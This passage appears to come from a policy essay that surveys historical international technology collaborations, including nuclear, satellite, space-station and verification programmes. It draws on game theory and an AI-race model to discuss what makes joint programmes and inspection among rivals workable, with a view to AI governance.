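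In January 1957 the French and West German defence ministers agreed to cooperate closely on armaments, and they had the text circulated within NATO (the National Security Archive holds a copy). In November they and their Italian colleague signed a protocol that secretly extended the cooperation to nuclear weapons. In April 1958 the three ministers agreed to pay for an enrichment plant in France, with France and West Germany each contributing 45% and Italy 10%. Italy probably had a different aim from the others. Nuti (2011), in *Italy's Nuclear Choices*, thinks it joined mainly to press the United States to share its own nuclear weapons more generously.

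The allies were uneasy about Franco-German work on advanced weapons. In August 1957 Max Isenbergh sent the State Department a paper on it (*Letter from Max Isenbergh, Special Assistant for Atomic Energy, to Robert Schaetzel*, 1957). The following February, France described the arrangement to the council of the Western European Union, a defence organisation that included Britain, as a joint regional programme in the interests of common defence (CVCE, *Extract from minutes of the 108th meeting of the WEU Council*, 1958). The British representative evidently suspected that there was more to it. He asked which weapons it covered, whether the three governments had signed anything else, and how other countries might take part, as the French ambassador, Jean Chauvel, told Paris the same day (*Telegram from Jean Chauvel to Christian Pineau*, 1958).

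American opposition does not seem to have ended the project. *Germany's new old nuclear dilemma* (Engelsberg Ideas) describes Eisenhower as relatively permissive towards it. Charles de Gaulle returned to power in June 1958, confirmed that France would have its own nuclear strike force, and stopped the nuclear cooperation within weeks. In September he proposed a directorate of France, Britain and the United States to coordinate strategy (CVCE), which would have excluded his former partners.

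De Gaulle could cancel the joint nuclear work because France held nearly all the sensitive knowledge and already had reactors making plutonium. It tested a plutonium bomb in February 1960 and built the enrichment plant with its own money. West Germany and Italy had been offering mainly funds, and only for enrichment, a route to the bomb that France could postpone. Some cooperation may have continued after the cancellation. The catalogue entry for the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Ministry of Defense Memorandum to the Minister of Defense Andreotti* (1960) refers to progress reports under the 1957 agreement and to "co-owned nuclear weapons", but by then the active work was more likely on conventional arms.

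### Urenco and the Khan leak

In the 1960s Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were each developing gas centrifuges. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall, leaving the gas towards the middle richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers link thousands of them into cascades. The three countries wanted reactor fuel without depending on American supplies. They signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970, one day before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force.

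Under the treaty the three countries would develop centrifuges and run enrichment plants together through joint companies, chiefly Urenco. Shareholders from each country held a third. The companies could not make weapons-grade uranium for bombs, and no partner could use the technology to help a state without nuclear weapons acquire them. A joint committee with one member from each government supervised the work. Its decisions on matters such as exports and technology transfers had to be unanimous, so each government had a veto. The veto mattered in the late 1970s, when the Dutch parliament wanted stricter safeguards before Urenco supplied Brazil, and the dispute put considerable strain on the partnership.

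Urenco's three partner countries combined their work gradually. Each began with its own working design, so none depended on the others for the basic idea. The early plants were at Capenhurst in England and Almelo in the Netherlands, and West German machines ran at the Almelo site. The first plant in West Germany opened only in 1985, and the three national operations merged into a single company in 1993.

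The arrangement nevertheless led to one of the most damaging leaks in nuclear history. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Europe, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that was a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. Khan had only a limited security clearance, but his employers needed someone who could read technical German. In late 1974 they sent him to Almelo for about two weeks to translate documents on an advanced West German centrifuge. India had tested a nuclear device that May, and Khan had already written to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. A colleague became suspicious and warned the firm, which moved him away from centrifuge work in 1975. That December he left for Pakistan with designs and lists of suppliers and did not return.

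A Dutch government inquiry concluded that Pakistan had probably obtained essential centrifuge knowledge through A. Q. Khan. Pakistan based its first centrifuge on a Dutch design and its second on the West German one. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not served the summons properly. By then his plant at Kahuta was enriching uranium. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

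The West German design leaked through a Dutch subcontractor's translation work, so West Germany suffered from a partner's security failure, as the United States had with Klaus Fuchs. But Khan also took Dutch designs, which a purely Dutch programme might have lost in the same way. The suppliers' names may have been as useful to him as the drawings, because Pakistan had to buy the many parts it could not make.

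Urenco now supplies centrifuges to outsiders as a "black box". The customer operates the machines and sells the enriched uranium but has no access to the technology inside. Urenco's plant in New Mexico, which opened in 2010, works this way. So does the French plant that replaced gaseous diffusion, even though the French nuclear company Areva bought half of the firm that makes the machines. The United States and France already had nuclear weapons, so the partners were mainly guarding against further leaks and commercial copying. Black-box supply protects well against customers, but it would not have stopped Khan, who worked on the supplier's side.

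### Intelsat

The United States led Intelsat from the beginning and could have built a satellite system alone. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, gives the fullest account of why the United States did not. Forethought wrote the report to recommend Intelsat as a model for AI, so it has some reason to stress the successes, but the terms it describes are specific enough to check.

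American officials wanted a victory in the space race and influence in developing countries. They expected the telephone company AT&T, if left to itself, to build a satellite system mainly for rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to work with other countries on a global system. European governments considered threatening to build a rival, realised that they did not have the technology, and negotiated as a group instead. In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and the Europeans signed interim agreements and promised to negotiate permanent ones later. This suited the Americans because they got control while the important technical choices were open, and the Europeans because they expected to be in a stronger position in the later negotiations.

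Each member's share determined its investment and its votes. The negotiators based the shares on expected telephone traffic and included long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share. Forethought puts that share at 60.1%, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%, but its other figures fit 61% better. Newcomers could take at most 17% of the votes, reducing every founder's share in proportion. That would have cut a 60.1% share to 49.9%, below the guaranteed minimum, but a 61% share only to 50.6%.

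The United States could block any decision, but on fourteen kinds of important decision it could not act alone. Those decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the vote. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia could then supply the extra votes, so the Europeans could not block these decisions permanently. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

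Through Intelsat, the allies received satellite service, a return on their investment, free access to inventions and technical data, and the right to own their ground stations. Their companies could win contracts in proportion to investment if they were competitive on price and quality. The Americans limited what they shared. COMSAT managed the system, armed forces built their own classified satellites, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military systems. The United States also did not share its rockets, which could carry warheads as well as satellites. When France and West Germany needed an American launch for their Symphonie satellites in the 1970s, the United States insisted that the satellites not compete commercially with Intelsat. France then had a strong argument for a European rocket, which became Ariane.

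Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Under the permanent agreements, in force from 1973, the American vote could not exceed 40%, however much the country used the system, and COMSAT had lost its role as manager by 1979. Members could also set up separate systems if they followed certain procedures. Intelsat lasted more than a quarter of a century after the United States lost control of it. Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, together with the end of the Cold War, led its members to privatise it in 2001, after it had achieved its founders' aims.

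### CERN and the limits of a civil charter

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is more open than any of these programmes. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, and it now has about twice as many members. Members pay according to national income, and each has one vote on the council. Under its convention, CERN has "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. Members therefore don't have to worry that a partner will withhold useful results, which are available even to countries that do not belong.

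CERN's civil charter matched what its founders wanted. Nuti recounts that Edoardo Amaldi, the Italian physicist who led the organisation while it was being planned, had stopped his nuclear fission research in 1941 because he feared he might have to work on military applications. CERN also had an easier task than Urenco, since nobody could turn its results directly into fuel or weapons.

A civil laboratory can still help a weapons programme through the people it trains. In 1956 the Soviet Union and its allies founded a research institute at Dubna, near Moscow. The Soviet Union paid half of the costs and China a fifth. The institute's rules, like CERN's, entitled every member to the results. Such openness removes one source of quarrels between partners, but it does not control what scientists do when they go home. Many of China's leading nuclear physicists worked at Dubna, among them Wang Ganchang,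 who became the institute's vice-director. Shen and Xia think that the institute largely laid the theoretical and personnel foundation for China's bomb.

### What made programmes last

| Programme | Who joined | What they shared | Who held the sensitive knowledge | Who could block | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet aid to China | Soviet Union, China | Plants, training, missiles; not the promised model bomb | Soviet Union | Soviet Union, by stopping deliveries | Soviet cancellation in 1959, withdrawal in 1960 |
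| French-Italian-German arrangement | France, West Germany, Italy | Plans and promises of money | Mostly France | In practice France | De Gaulle stopped the nuclear part in 1958 |
| Urenco | Britain, Netherlands, West Germany | Centrifuge technology, plants and profits | All three; outside customers get a black box | Each government | Still operating |
| Intelsat | United States and allies, later over 100 countries | Satellite service, profits, inventions and data | United States at first, especially rockets | United States alone; allies together on major decisions | Privatised in 2001 |
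| CERN | Twelve European states, later about twice as many | All results, with everyone | Nobody | A majority on most questions | Still operating |

These cases give little support to the leadership part of the hypothesis that joint programmes last where one partner leads or where the output is not itself a weapon. The Soviet Union was far ahead of China, and their programme broke down in under three years. The United States was far ahead of Britain under the Quebec Agreement, and that partnership barely outlived the war. Urenco and CERN have lasted for more than half a century without a dominant member. American leadership did help Intelsat start quickly, but Intelsat lasted partly because the United States had agreed in advance to renegotiate its control of the organisation.

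The civil-output explanation fits all five cases, and it is plausible. A country that receives a working bomb design no longer needs the partner that supplied it, and may use the weapon in ways that endanger that partner. The supplier therefore has most reason to stop just before the final delivery, as Khrushchev did. By contrast, a country that buys enriched uranium or satellite time still needs its supplier the next year, because it has to buy more.

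However, the civil programmes differed from the weapons programmes in other ways. Urenco, Intelsat and CERN rested on public agreements with voting rules, and Urenco and Intelsat earned money for their members. The Soviet and French weapons programmes rested on secret agreements that one leader could cancel. Secrecy and the lack of a common institution may have harmed these programmes as much as the aim of building a weapon did. Five cases are too few to separate these causes, particularly since governments that build bombs usually want secrecy.

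Two projects outside this group are counterexamples. In the 1960s several European countries jointly developed a civil rocket called Europa, with Britain, France and West Germany each building a stage. It never put a satellite into orbit, and the organisation behind it closed in 1975. Britain, West Germany and Italy jointly developed the Tornado, a combat aircraft, and built nearly a thousand. So a joint programme can fail even when its output is civil, and partners can build weapons together if sharing the design does not make any of them a nuclear power.

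The choice of cases can make the pattern look stronger than it is. CERN, Urenco and Intelsat are well known partly because they lasted, and advocates of new joint programmes pick them as models. Historians have written less about civil projects that collapsed early, and secret weapons projects may have left no public record. A fair test would cover every joint programme that governments seriously negotiated, including those they never built, such as the Euratom enrichment plant.

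## What rivals have been willing to build or share

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, worked together even while they aimed thousands of nuclear weapons at each other. They docked spacecraft, built a space station, discussed how to lock nuclear warheads and measured each other's nuclear tests. Only the station was a joint programme in the full sense. The others were exchanges or inspections, but they show what a state will let a rival's engineers see.

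### From Apollo-Soyuz to the space station

In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, agreed to link an American and a Soviet spacecraft in orbit, and the crews did so in July 1975. Apollo's cabin held almost pure oxygen at about a third of normal air pressure, while Soyuz carried ordinary air, so the Americans built a small module as an airlock between them. The engineers agreed on how the docking surfaces would fit together, and each country then built its own half without having to know much about what was behind the other's docking ring.

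Little followed for almost two decades. The two governments discussed docking an American shuttle with a Soviet station but dropped the idea. In 1982 Ronald Reagan let their space agreement lapse over martial law in Poland, and two years later he announced a station that the United States would build with its allies. By 1993 the project was far over budget, and that June it survived in the House of Representatives by one vote. Russia had a working station, Mir, and years of experience with long flights, but very little money.

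Washington also worried about where Russian rocket engineers would go if nobody paid them, and this security concern was a reason to bring Russia in as a partner. The Russian agency Glavkosmos had agreed to sell India rocket engines and the technology for making them. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on both sides of the deal because it thought the technology could help India build missiles. Russia agreed in July 1993 to withhold the technology. In September the United States and Russia announced that they would build a space station together, and NASA went on to pay Russia $400 million for flights to Mir and related work.

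It is hard to say how well this stopped missile exports. India had to develop its own engine, which first flew successfully in 2014. But Russian organisations were still helping Iran's missile programme in the late 1990s. In 2000 Congress barred most new payments to the Russian space agency for the station unless the president certified that Russia was opposing such transfers. The United States had hoped the station would give it influence over Russia, but by 2005 NASA's need for seats on Soyuz had given Russia some influence too, and Congress had to relax the rule.

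The partners in the International Space Station signed an agreement in 1998 that lets each keep ownership and legal control of the modules it supplies. Partners must share the technical data needed to make the parts work together, but they can mark data as restricted. The national contributions overlapped somewhat, since a Moscow factory built the first module, Zarya, with American money. The Russian and American halves of the station also depend on each other. Russian engines raise its orbit, while American solar panels supply much of its power and American gyroscopes keep it steady. This dependence delayed all the partners early on, when Russia ran short of money and its main living module arrived about two years late.

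The station survived Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, although the head of the Russian space agency hinted that it might fall out of orbit without Russian help. That July NASA and the Russian agency agreed to exchange seats, and in the autumn an American flew on a Soyuz and a Russian on an American capsule. Russia later said that it would stay until 2028. Europe ended its joint Mars rover mission with Russia within months of the invasion, but the rover could wait for a new partner. The station probably survived more because of mutual dependence than goodwill, since neither NASA nor Russia could safely run it alone with people aboard.

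### China and the Wolf Amendment

China has never been a partner in the International Space Station. In 2011 Representative Frank Wolf, who chaired the subcommittee that funds NASA, added a clause to a spending law that barred the agency from using its money for any bilateral programme with China unless Congress specifically allowed it. The clause also barred NASA from hosting official Chinese visitors at its sites. Congress has renewed it in later spending laws, and it now permits some contacts if NASA certifies, after consulting the FBI, that they carry no risk of passing on technology with security implications and involve no officials linked to human rights abuses.

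China's leaders approved a crewed space programme in 1992, nineteen years before the ban, with a station as its final stage. The dates therefore do not support the criticism that the ban pushed China into building its own station, Tiangong, which has had a permanent crew since 2022. But because of the ban, NASA had no stake in Tiangong and no engineers who knew their Chinese counterparts well.

The station's design could have accommodated China, since a Chinese module would have exposed no more technology than a Russian one. But Russia in 1993 was a weakened rival with experience NASA wanted, while China in 2011 was a rising rival with little that NASA lacked. Wolf also objected to China's treatment of its own citizens, an objection that could not have been resolved by dividing the hardware differently.

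### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. It interrupts a circuit that the weapon needs to arm, and closes it only when someone enters the right code. Later models also disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. The lock is meant to stop a thief, a rogue officer or an ally's soldiers from using the weapon. It does little to prevent an explosion in a fire or a crash, so designers use other devices for that. The Americans adopted the idea after members of Congress toured NATO bases in 1960 and found American bombs on allied aircraft with very few Americans guarding them. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe.

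In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described American precautions against unauthorized nuclear launches in a public speech in Michigan. The administration wanted the Soviet Union to hear it. McNaughton explained the general idea but gave no circuit diagrams. Sharing the idea carried little risk, because locks could stop a Soviet officer from firing at Americans without orders and would not make Soviet missiles more accurate. The Soviet Union did build locking devices, though how much they owed to the American disclosure is unclear.

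The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that this kind of sharing depends on how complex the technology is as well as on politics. The early locks were simple enough that Soviet engineers could work out the details from a description. Later ones are built deep into the warhead so that nobody can bypass them. Helping another country make one takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that engineers pass on by working together. It is hard to give that help without learning how the other side's warhead works or revealing how one's own does, so it requires scientists who already trust each other and know what to leave out.

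Russian and American weapons scientists had built some of that trust by the 1990s. In 1994 their governments signed an agreement to exchange unclassified information on warhead safety and security. The United States also gave Russia armoured blankets and safer railway wagons for moving warheads, neither of which required anyone to look inside a warhead.

Washington refused when Chinese scientists showed interest in its locks in the 1990s, and contacts between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended in 1999 amid accusations of Chinese nuclear spying. Pakistan got help after 2001, but not with locks. Sanger and Broad reported in *The New York Times* in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million securing Pakistan's arsenal, including helicopters and night-vision equipment. American lawyers thought that supplying locks would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does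 not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state. The Pakistanis also feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their bombs. This fits Ding's argument well, since a country can inspect a foreign helicopter much more easily than a foreign circuit inside its own warhead.

The United States and China opened a joint training centre outside Beijing in 2016, but their official work on nuclear security has since stopped as well. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, attributes this to strategic competition and reports that only the expert talks it helps to organise continue.

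### Measuring each other's bombs

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the explosive energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Both said they were observing the limit, but the US Senate took sixteen years to approve the treaty. The official reason was that nobody could measure Soviet tests accurately enough.

Seismologists estimate a test's yield from the size of the waves it sends through the earth. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the hot rock under the Nevada test site weakens these waves, while the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan does not, so a formula based on Nevada overestimates Soviet yields. The formula put an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska at 300 kilotons. In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific reviewers accepted that a correction was needed but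 recommended one about half as large as the data suggested. From 1981 American officials repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations of the limit on test yields. With the best estimate of the correction, the Soviet results were consistent with compliance.

Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. The cable has to be placed precisely, since an error of one metre in its distance from the bomb can change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

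In December 1987 the two governments agreed to test their methods on explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons, one or two at each country's site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. They called the project the Joint Verification Experiment. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Both teams brought their own instruments to each test. The US Air Force flew heavy equipment into the Soviet Union, including one 130,000-pound consignment, according to captions in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site*. The Soviet hosts let the Americans use their own drilling rig, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*.

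The hosts still had to protect the design of the bomb. A companion treaty of 1976 on peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those for digging canals, offered a precedent. The Soviet negotiator Timerbaev (2007) recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that it let foreign observers attend large explosions but gave them no access to the device or to information about its construction. CORRTEX suited this principle because the cable could go in a separate hole and measure only what happened in the rock. At Semipalatinsk, specialists from both countries posed for a photograph beside the closed container before it went underground. In a statement on the day of the Soviet test, the White House claimed that the method had proved effective and non-intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988).

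In the Nevada test, CORRTEX reportedly put the Americans' own explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that the seismic instruments Washington had dismissed gave the planned 140. The excess was within CORRTEX's stated error of 30 per cent, so it did not show that the Americans had cheated. But the result was poor evidence that CORRTEX was the better method, and a study that year by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that well-calibrated seismic measurement could do about as well.

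The experiment nevertheless gave both governments enough confidence to finish the verification rules. The Senate approved the treaty in September 1990, and it came into force on 11 December. The protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974) gave each country the right to measure any test by the other with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The host would dig the measuring hole, normally about 11 metres from the one holding the bomb, and the visitors could put up to six cables in it. They could also take rock samples, and had to leave the host copies of their survey data. The last Soviet test had taken place on 24 October, seven weeks before the treaty came into force, so the Americans never used these rights on a Soviet test.

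The contact between the scientists outlasted the project. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, in *Joint Verification Experiment*, describes the project as the first chance for people from the two countries' weapons laboratories to work together, and reports that both sides trace their later cooperation to it. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought that meeting American physicists mattered more than the measurements. Participants tend to remember such projects fondly, but other records are less warm. According to the summary of the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004), both delegations included intelligence agents, and the Soviet visitors' presence caused tension among the site's workers. The cooperation went ahead despite the agents, presumably because each side had already decided what it would not show.

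### What made sharing tolerable

One explanation for these cases is that rivals can cooperate when the scope is narrow, the parts are separable, and the knowledge helps safety more than attack. Separability has the best support. The docking ring, the station's modules and the measuring hole each let engineers work up to a boundary without explaining the technology behind it. Sharing became much harder where that boundary disappeared, as with a modern lock inside a warhead. The Baruch Plan of 1946 also lacked such a boundary, since its survey of Soviet uranium might have exposed the Soviet bomb programme.

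Narrow scope helped with the docking in 1975 and the tests in 1988, but it cannot be necessary, because rivals also built the space station together, and it is one of the largest engineering projects ever undertaken. The partnership might even have been more fragile if the station had been smaller, since a government loses little by cancelling a modest exchange, as the fate of the nuclear security work with China suggests. This is also a reason for caution about the US-China AI incident channel, which either side could stop using at any time.

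The claim about safety knowledge fits the early locks best. It fits the test measurements less well, because they let each side learn the yield of the other's weapon, though nothing more. It hardly fits the station, where the partners dealt with the military value of rockets by not sharing their designs.

The Wolf Amendment shows that these features are not enough without political will. A government also has to think it gains from the rival's participation, or that an accident on the rival's side would affect it too.

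### Does safety help keep dangerous weapons in place?

Critics of safety aid argue that a weapon less likely to go off by mistake is easier to keep. A general with reliable locks can spread bombs across more bases, and a legislature that might have demanded their removal may let them stay. The American locks had a similar effect, easing the alarm members of Congress felt at what they had seen in Europe in 1960 while the bombs stayed there.

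The objection seems weaker for locks in a rival's arsenal. The Soviet Union was going to keep its missiles with or without the American idea, so the realistic alternative to a locked Soviet weapon was an unlocked one. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, made a similar case for helping any country that had already acquired the bomb. His argument is harder to accept for a state still deciding whether to build one, because an offer of help with locks might suggest that other countries would come to tolerate its bomb.

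The objection is stronger for the Joint Verification Experiment, because a complete test ban was a realistic alternative. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and offered to make this permanent if the United States joined. The United States declined, and Soviet tests resumed in February 1987. The Reagan Library statement from the day of the Nevada test said that the United States must keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. CORRTEX needs a hole dug beside the bomb in advance, so it can't detect secret tests, as a complete ban would require. A senior Pentagon official wrote soon after leaving office in 1988 that some of his colleagues saw this limitation as a virtue, because working on the method left less time to pursue a ban.

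Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the strategy worked and that the dispute over measurement delayed a ban. They also point to a conflict of interest, since the agencies that judged whether limits could be verified opposed further limits. They make a good case that the dispute contributed to the delay, but they probably give it too much weight as a cause. The Reagan administration opposed a ban for its own reasons and would have looked for another objection if this one had failed. The delay was also short. The Soviet Union began a new moratorium in October 1991, and Congress imposed an American one in 1992. By then American seismic stations were running inside the former Soviet Union. A private environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences had set up the first in 1986. Unlike CORRTEX, these stations could detect unannounced tests.

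## When joining pays: incentives, trust and inspection

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted atomic weapons under control, but each wanted the other to take the first big risk. Two governments can get stuck like this even when both would do better in a joint programme than in a race. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers several explanations, which call for different remedies.

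### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and both serve longer sentences than if both had kept quiet. A state in this position would rather race than join even if it were certain that its partner would join, so more trust would not help.

The stag hunt is a game based on a story told by Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare. A hunter who expects the others to stay will stay too, because a share of the stag is worth more than a hare. He leaves only if he thinks someone else is about to. Cheating is therefore a problem only when the hunters don't trust each other to stay.

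The political scientist Robert Jervis used the stag hunt in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) to explain how states that only want to be safe can still end up arming against each other. One state's precautions make its neighbours less safe, so they take precautions as well. Jervis thought the problem was worst when attacking was easier than defending and when nobody could tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Dual-use technology makes intentions even harder to judge, since the activity that alarms a neighbour may not be military.

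### A worked example

This table uses hypothetical numbers to show what one state gets, depending on what it and the other state do. A state that joins puts its effort into the joint programme and gives up its own. A state that races keeps a separate programme, openly or in secret.

| | The other joins | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| This state joins | 8 | 0 |
| This state races | 6 | 3 |

Let q be the chance that the other state keeps its word. Joining is then worth 8q on average, and racing is worth 6q + 3(1 − q). Joining is the better choice when 8q > 6q + 3(1 − q), or q > 0.6. A government that thinks its partner has an even chance of cheating will therefore race, although it would prefer both to join. If the partner reasons the same way, it will race too, and each will take the other's behaviour as proof that it was right.

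Suppose that racing alone is worth 9 instead of 6, because the winner would gain a decisive military lead. Joining would then be the better choice only if q were above 1.5, which is impossible for a probability, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A joint programme can itself raise the value of racing alone, because a partner with a secret programme at home can use what it learns from the shared one. James Conant had a similar worry in 1942, when he wanted to stop giving the British information they could use only after the war.

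Suppose instead that racing alone is still worth 6 but a race between the two is worth only 1, because it would probably end in an accident or a war. Joining is then the better choice once q > 1/3. The state has less to lose by trusting its partner, even though the partner is no more honest than before. Niels Bohr's argument for approaching Stalin in 1944 was largely of this kind.

If a betrayed partner could still get 2 instead of 0, the threshold would again fall to 1/3. A state might secure that payoff by keeping enough engineers at home to restart its own work, or by insisting on an order of steps that never leaves it badly exposed, which is the staging problem of 1946. The consultants who wanted to spread the Atomic Development Authority's plants among several countries were trying to raise the same payoff. From outside, however, a reserve team at home looks much like the beginning of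 a secret programme, so it may reduce the other side's trust.

### Gains compared with a rival

So far we have assumed that each state cares only about its own payoff. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states also care about relative gains, or how much they gain compared with a partner, because that partner may later become an enemy. In his formula, the value of cooperation to a state is its own gain minus k times the amount by which its partner gains more, where k is small between close allies and large between rivals.

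In the example, the formula doesn't change the payoffs of 8 and 3, because both states get the same amount. If it counts being ahead as a gain as well as being behind as a loss, racing alone is worth 6 + 6k, since the state ends up 6 ahead, and joining alone is worth −6k. Joining then pays only when q > (3 + 6k)/5. With k at 0.25, the state has to be more than 90% sure that its partner will join. Once k reaches 1/3, joining never pays, so even a fairly mild concern with relative position can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

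However, Grieco thought that states mainly fear falling behind and do not value being ahead in the same way. If being ahead brings no added benefit, a k of 0.25 raises the threshold only to about 0.69, and the state will always join if it has enough trust. It therefore matters a good deal whether a rival wants to be ahead or fears falling behind, which is hard to tell from outside.

Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that relative gains are a serious problem mainly when there are only two important states. When there are many, two states that cooperate both gain on the rest, and a state that refuses every deal falls behind those that accept some. Robert Powell added the same year that a gap in gains matters only if the state that is ahead could use it in a war. Both points seem right, and they suggest that relative gains should have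 been a minor obstacle for CERN, which had twelve founding states and produced non-military results, and a large one for the atomic authority. AI is closer to the atomic authority as long as the United States and China are well ahead of other states.

### Inspection and what else it reveals

If trust is the problem, a state could let its partner inspect it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states so seldom do this, even though both sides could save money by avoiding an arms race. In their model, one state may secretly arm and another monitors it. In each round the secret effort succeeds with probability λ, and success is impossible to hide. If the effort fails, the monitor still detects it with probability τ. The chance of exposure in one round is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ). If λ is 10% and τ is 50%, the chance is 55%.

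A state will keep the deal if the chance that its cheating is detected, multiplied by what it would lose if the deal collapsed, is at least as large as the expected gain from cheating minus the cost of cheating. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. Weapons that are quicker to build or more decisive therefore need closer monitoring. Their security requirement is that the monitoring state must not learn so much that it would gain more by attacking or outbuilding the other side than by keeping the deal.

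Inspection must reveal enough to detect cheating without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. The conflict between these requirements is called the transparency-security trade-off. Coe and Vaynman show that without this trade-off, some deal is always possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With good enough monitoring, cheating leaves both sides about where they would have been with no deal, while honouring the deal saves them both money. Mistrust alone should therefore not prevent an agreement between states that can inspect each other safely.

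In the worked example, suppose that inspection raises q from 0.5 to 0.7, which would be enough under the original numbers. But the inspectors also learn where the state is weak, so the payoff from being betrayed falls from 0 to −3. The threshold rises to 0.75, so the state still does not join.

Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to catch serious cheating. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so aircraft limits would have needed inspectors. The British Admiralty opposed inspection partly because some of its stocks had fallen dangerously low, a risk it could accept only if other countries didn't know.

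Coe and Vaynman also examine Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that had hidden the weapons work. That office was also responsible for Saddam's personal safety, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, but Saddam may have been trying to protect himself.

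The trade-off can change. In talks on medium-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them itself because of what Soviet inspectors would see. In the second round, it suggested inspecting a single production plant, using a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The treaty followed in 1987. Better equipment was part of the reason, but Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals' objections were more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting the country.

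Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure shows how much those races mattered, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman also chose the settings for variety, not at random. Officials' own papers are more convincing evidence, because the Admiralty and the CIA both described the problem in much the same terms as the theory.

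They suggest using a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state has complied. This would avoid the trade-off if both sides trusted the inspector to be fair and to keep secrets, which Iraq had good reason to doubt. They also expect fewer difficulties at sites with no other secrets nearby. A joint laboratory could be such a site, since the partners could keep it well away from their own military work. But sharing a building would not show the partners whether either government had a second team at home, so they would still need a way to check each other's territory. Such checks would be harder for AI than for nuclear plants. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI systems as they would count planes or missiles, and that measurements of what the systems can do are often wrong.

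### Models of technology races

Another group of models concerns states or companies that are already racing and must decide how much risk to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The model also includes enmity between teams, which runs from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

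If all the teams know each other's skill, the second-best team will cut its safety to overtake the leader whenever it prefers a risky win to a safe defeat. To stay ahead, the leader must cut its own safety to its lead divided by the level of enmity. A lead of 0.2 with an enmity of 1 gives a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to 60%. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe and still stay ahead. Close races between bitter rivals are the most dangerous, and extra teams can increase the danger.

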